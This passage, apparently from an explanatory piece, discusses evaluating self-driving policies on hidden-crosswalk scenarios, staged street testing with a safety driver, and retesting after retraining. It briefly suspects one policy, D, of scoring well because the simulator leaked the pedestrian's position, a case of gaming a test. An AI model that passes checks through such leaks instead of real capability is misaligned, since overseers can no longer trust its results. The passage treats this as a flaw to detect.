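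Policy D's results are suspiciously good. A car that can't see the pedestrian should slow about equally often whether or not one is there. D slowed for only 60 of the empty crosswalks, so it should have arrived too fast about 240 times when there was a pedestrian. Unless it swerved every time, something revealed the pedestrian, such as feet visible under the truck or a position that the simulator passed to the policy by mistake.

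The next tests for Policy A are a crosswalk hidden by a queue of cars, for near transfer, and a left turn near the crest of a hill, for far transfer. If the policy passes only the first, the company can allow it on streets with parked and queueing vehicles and plan routes that avoid left turns near hill crests.

The next stage is testing on real streets in daylight, with a person ready to take over. If a pedestrian steps out at one truck in 10,000, the cars would have to pass three million trucks to meet 300 pedestrians. But the company can record the cars' speed at every hidden crosswalk, whether or not anyone is there. If A slows at only 430 of the first 500, the simulation was not realistic enough and the company should keep the person in the car. If it slows at nearly all of them, the company can remove the person for daytime driving. Before allowing A to drive alone at night or in rain,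 the company should repeat the count in those conditions with someone back in the car. After any retraining, the new version has to repeat the 900 simulated runs, however good the old version's record was.
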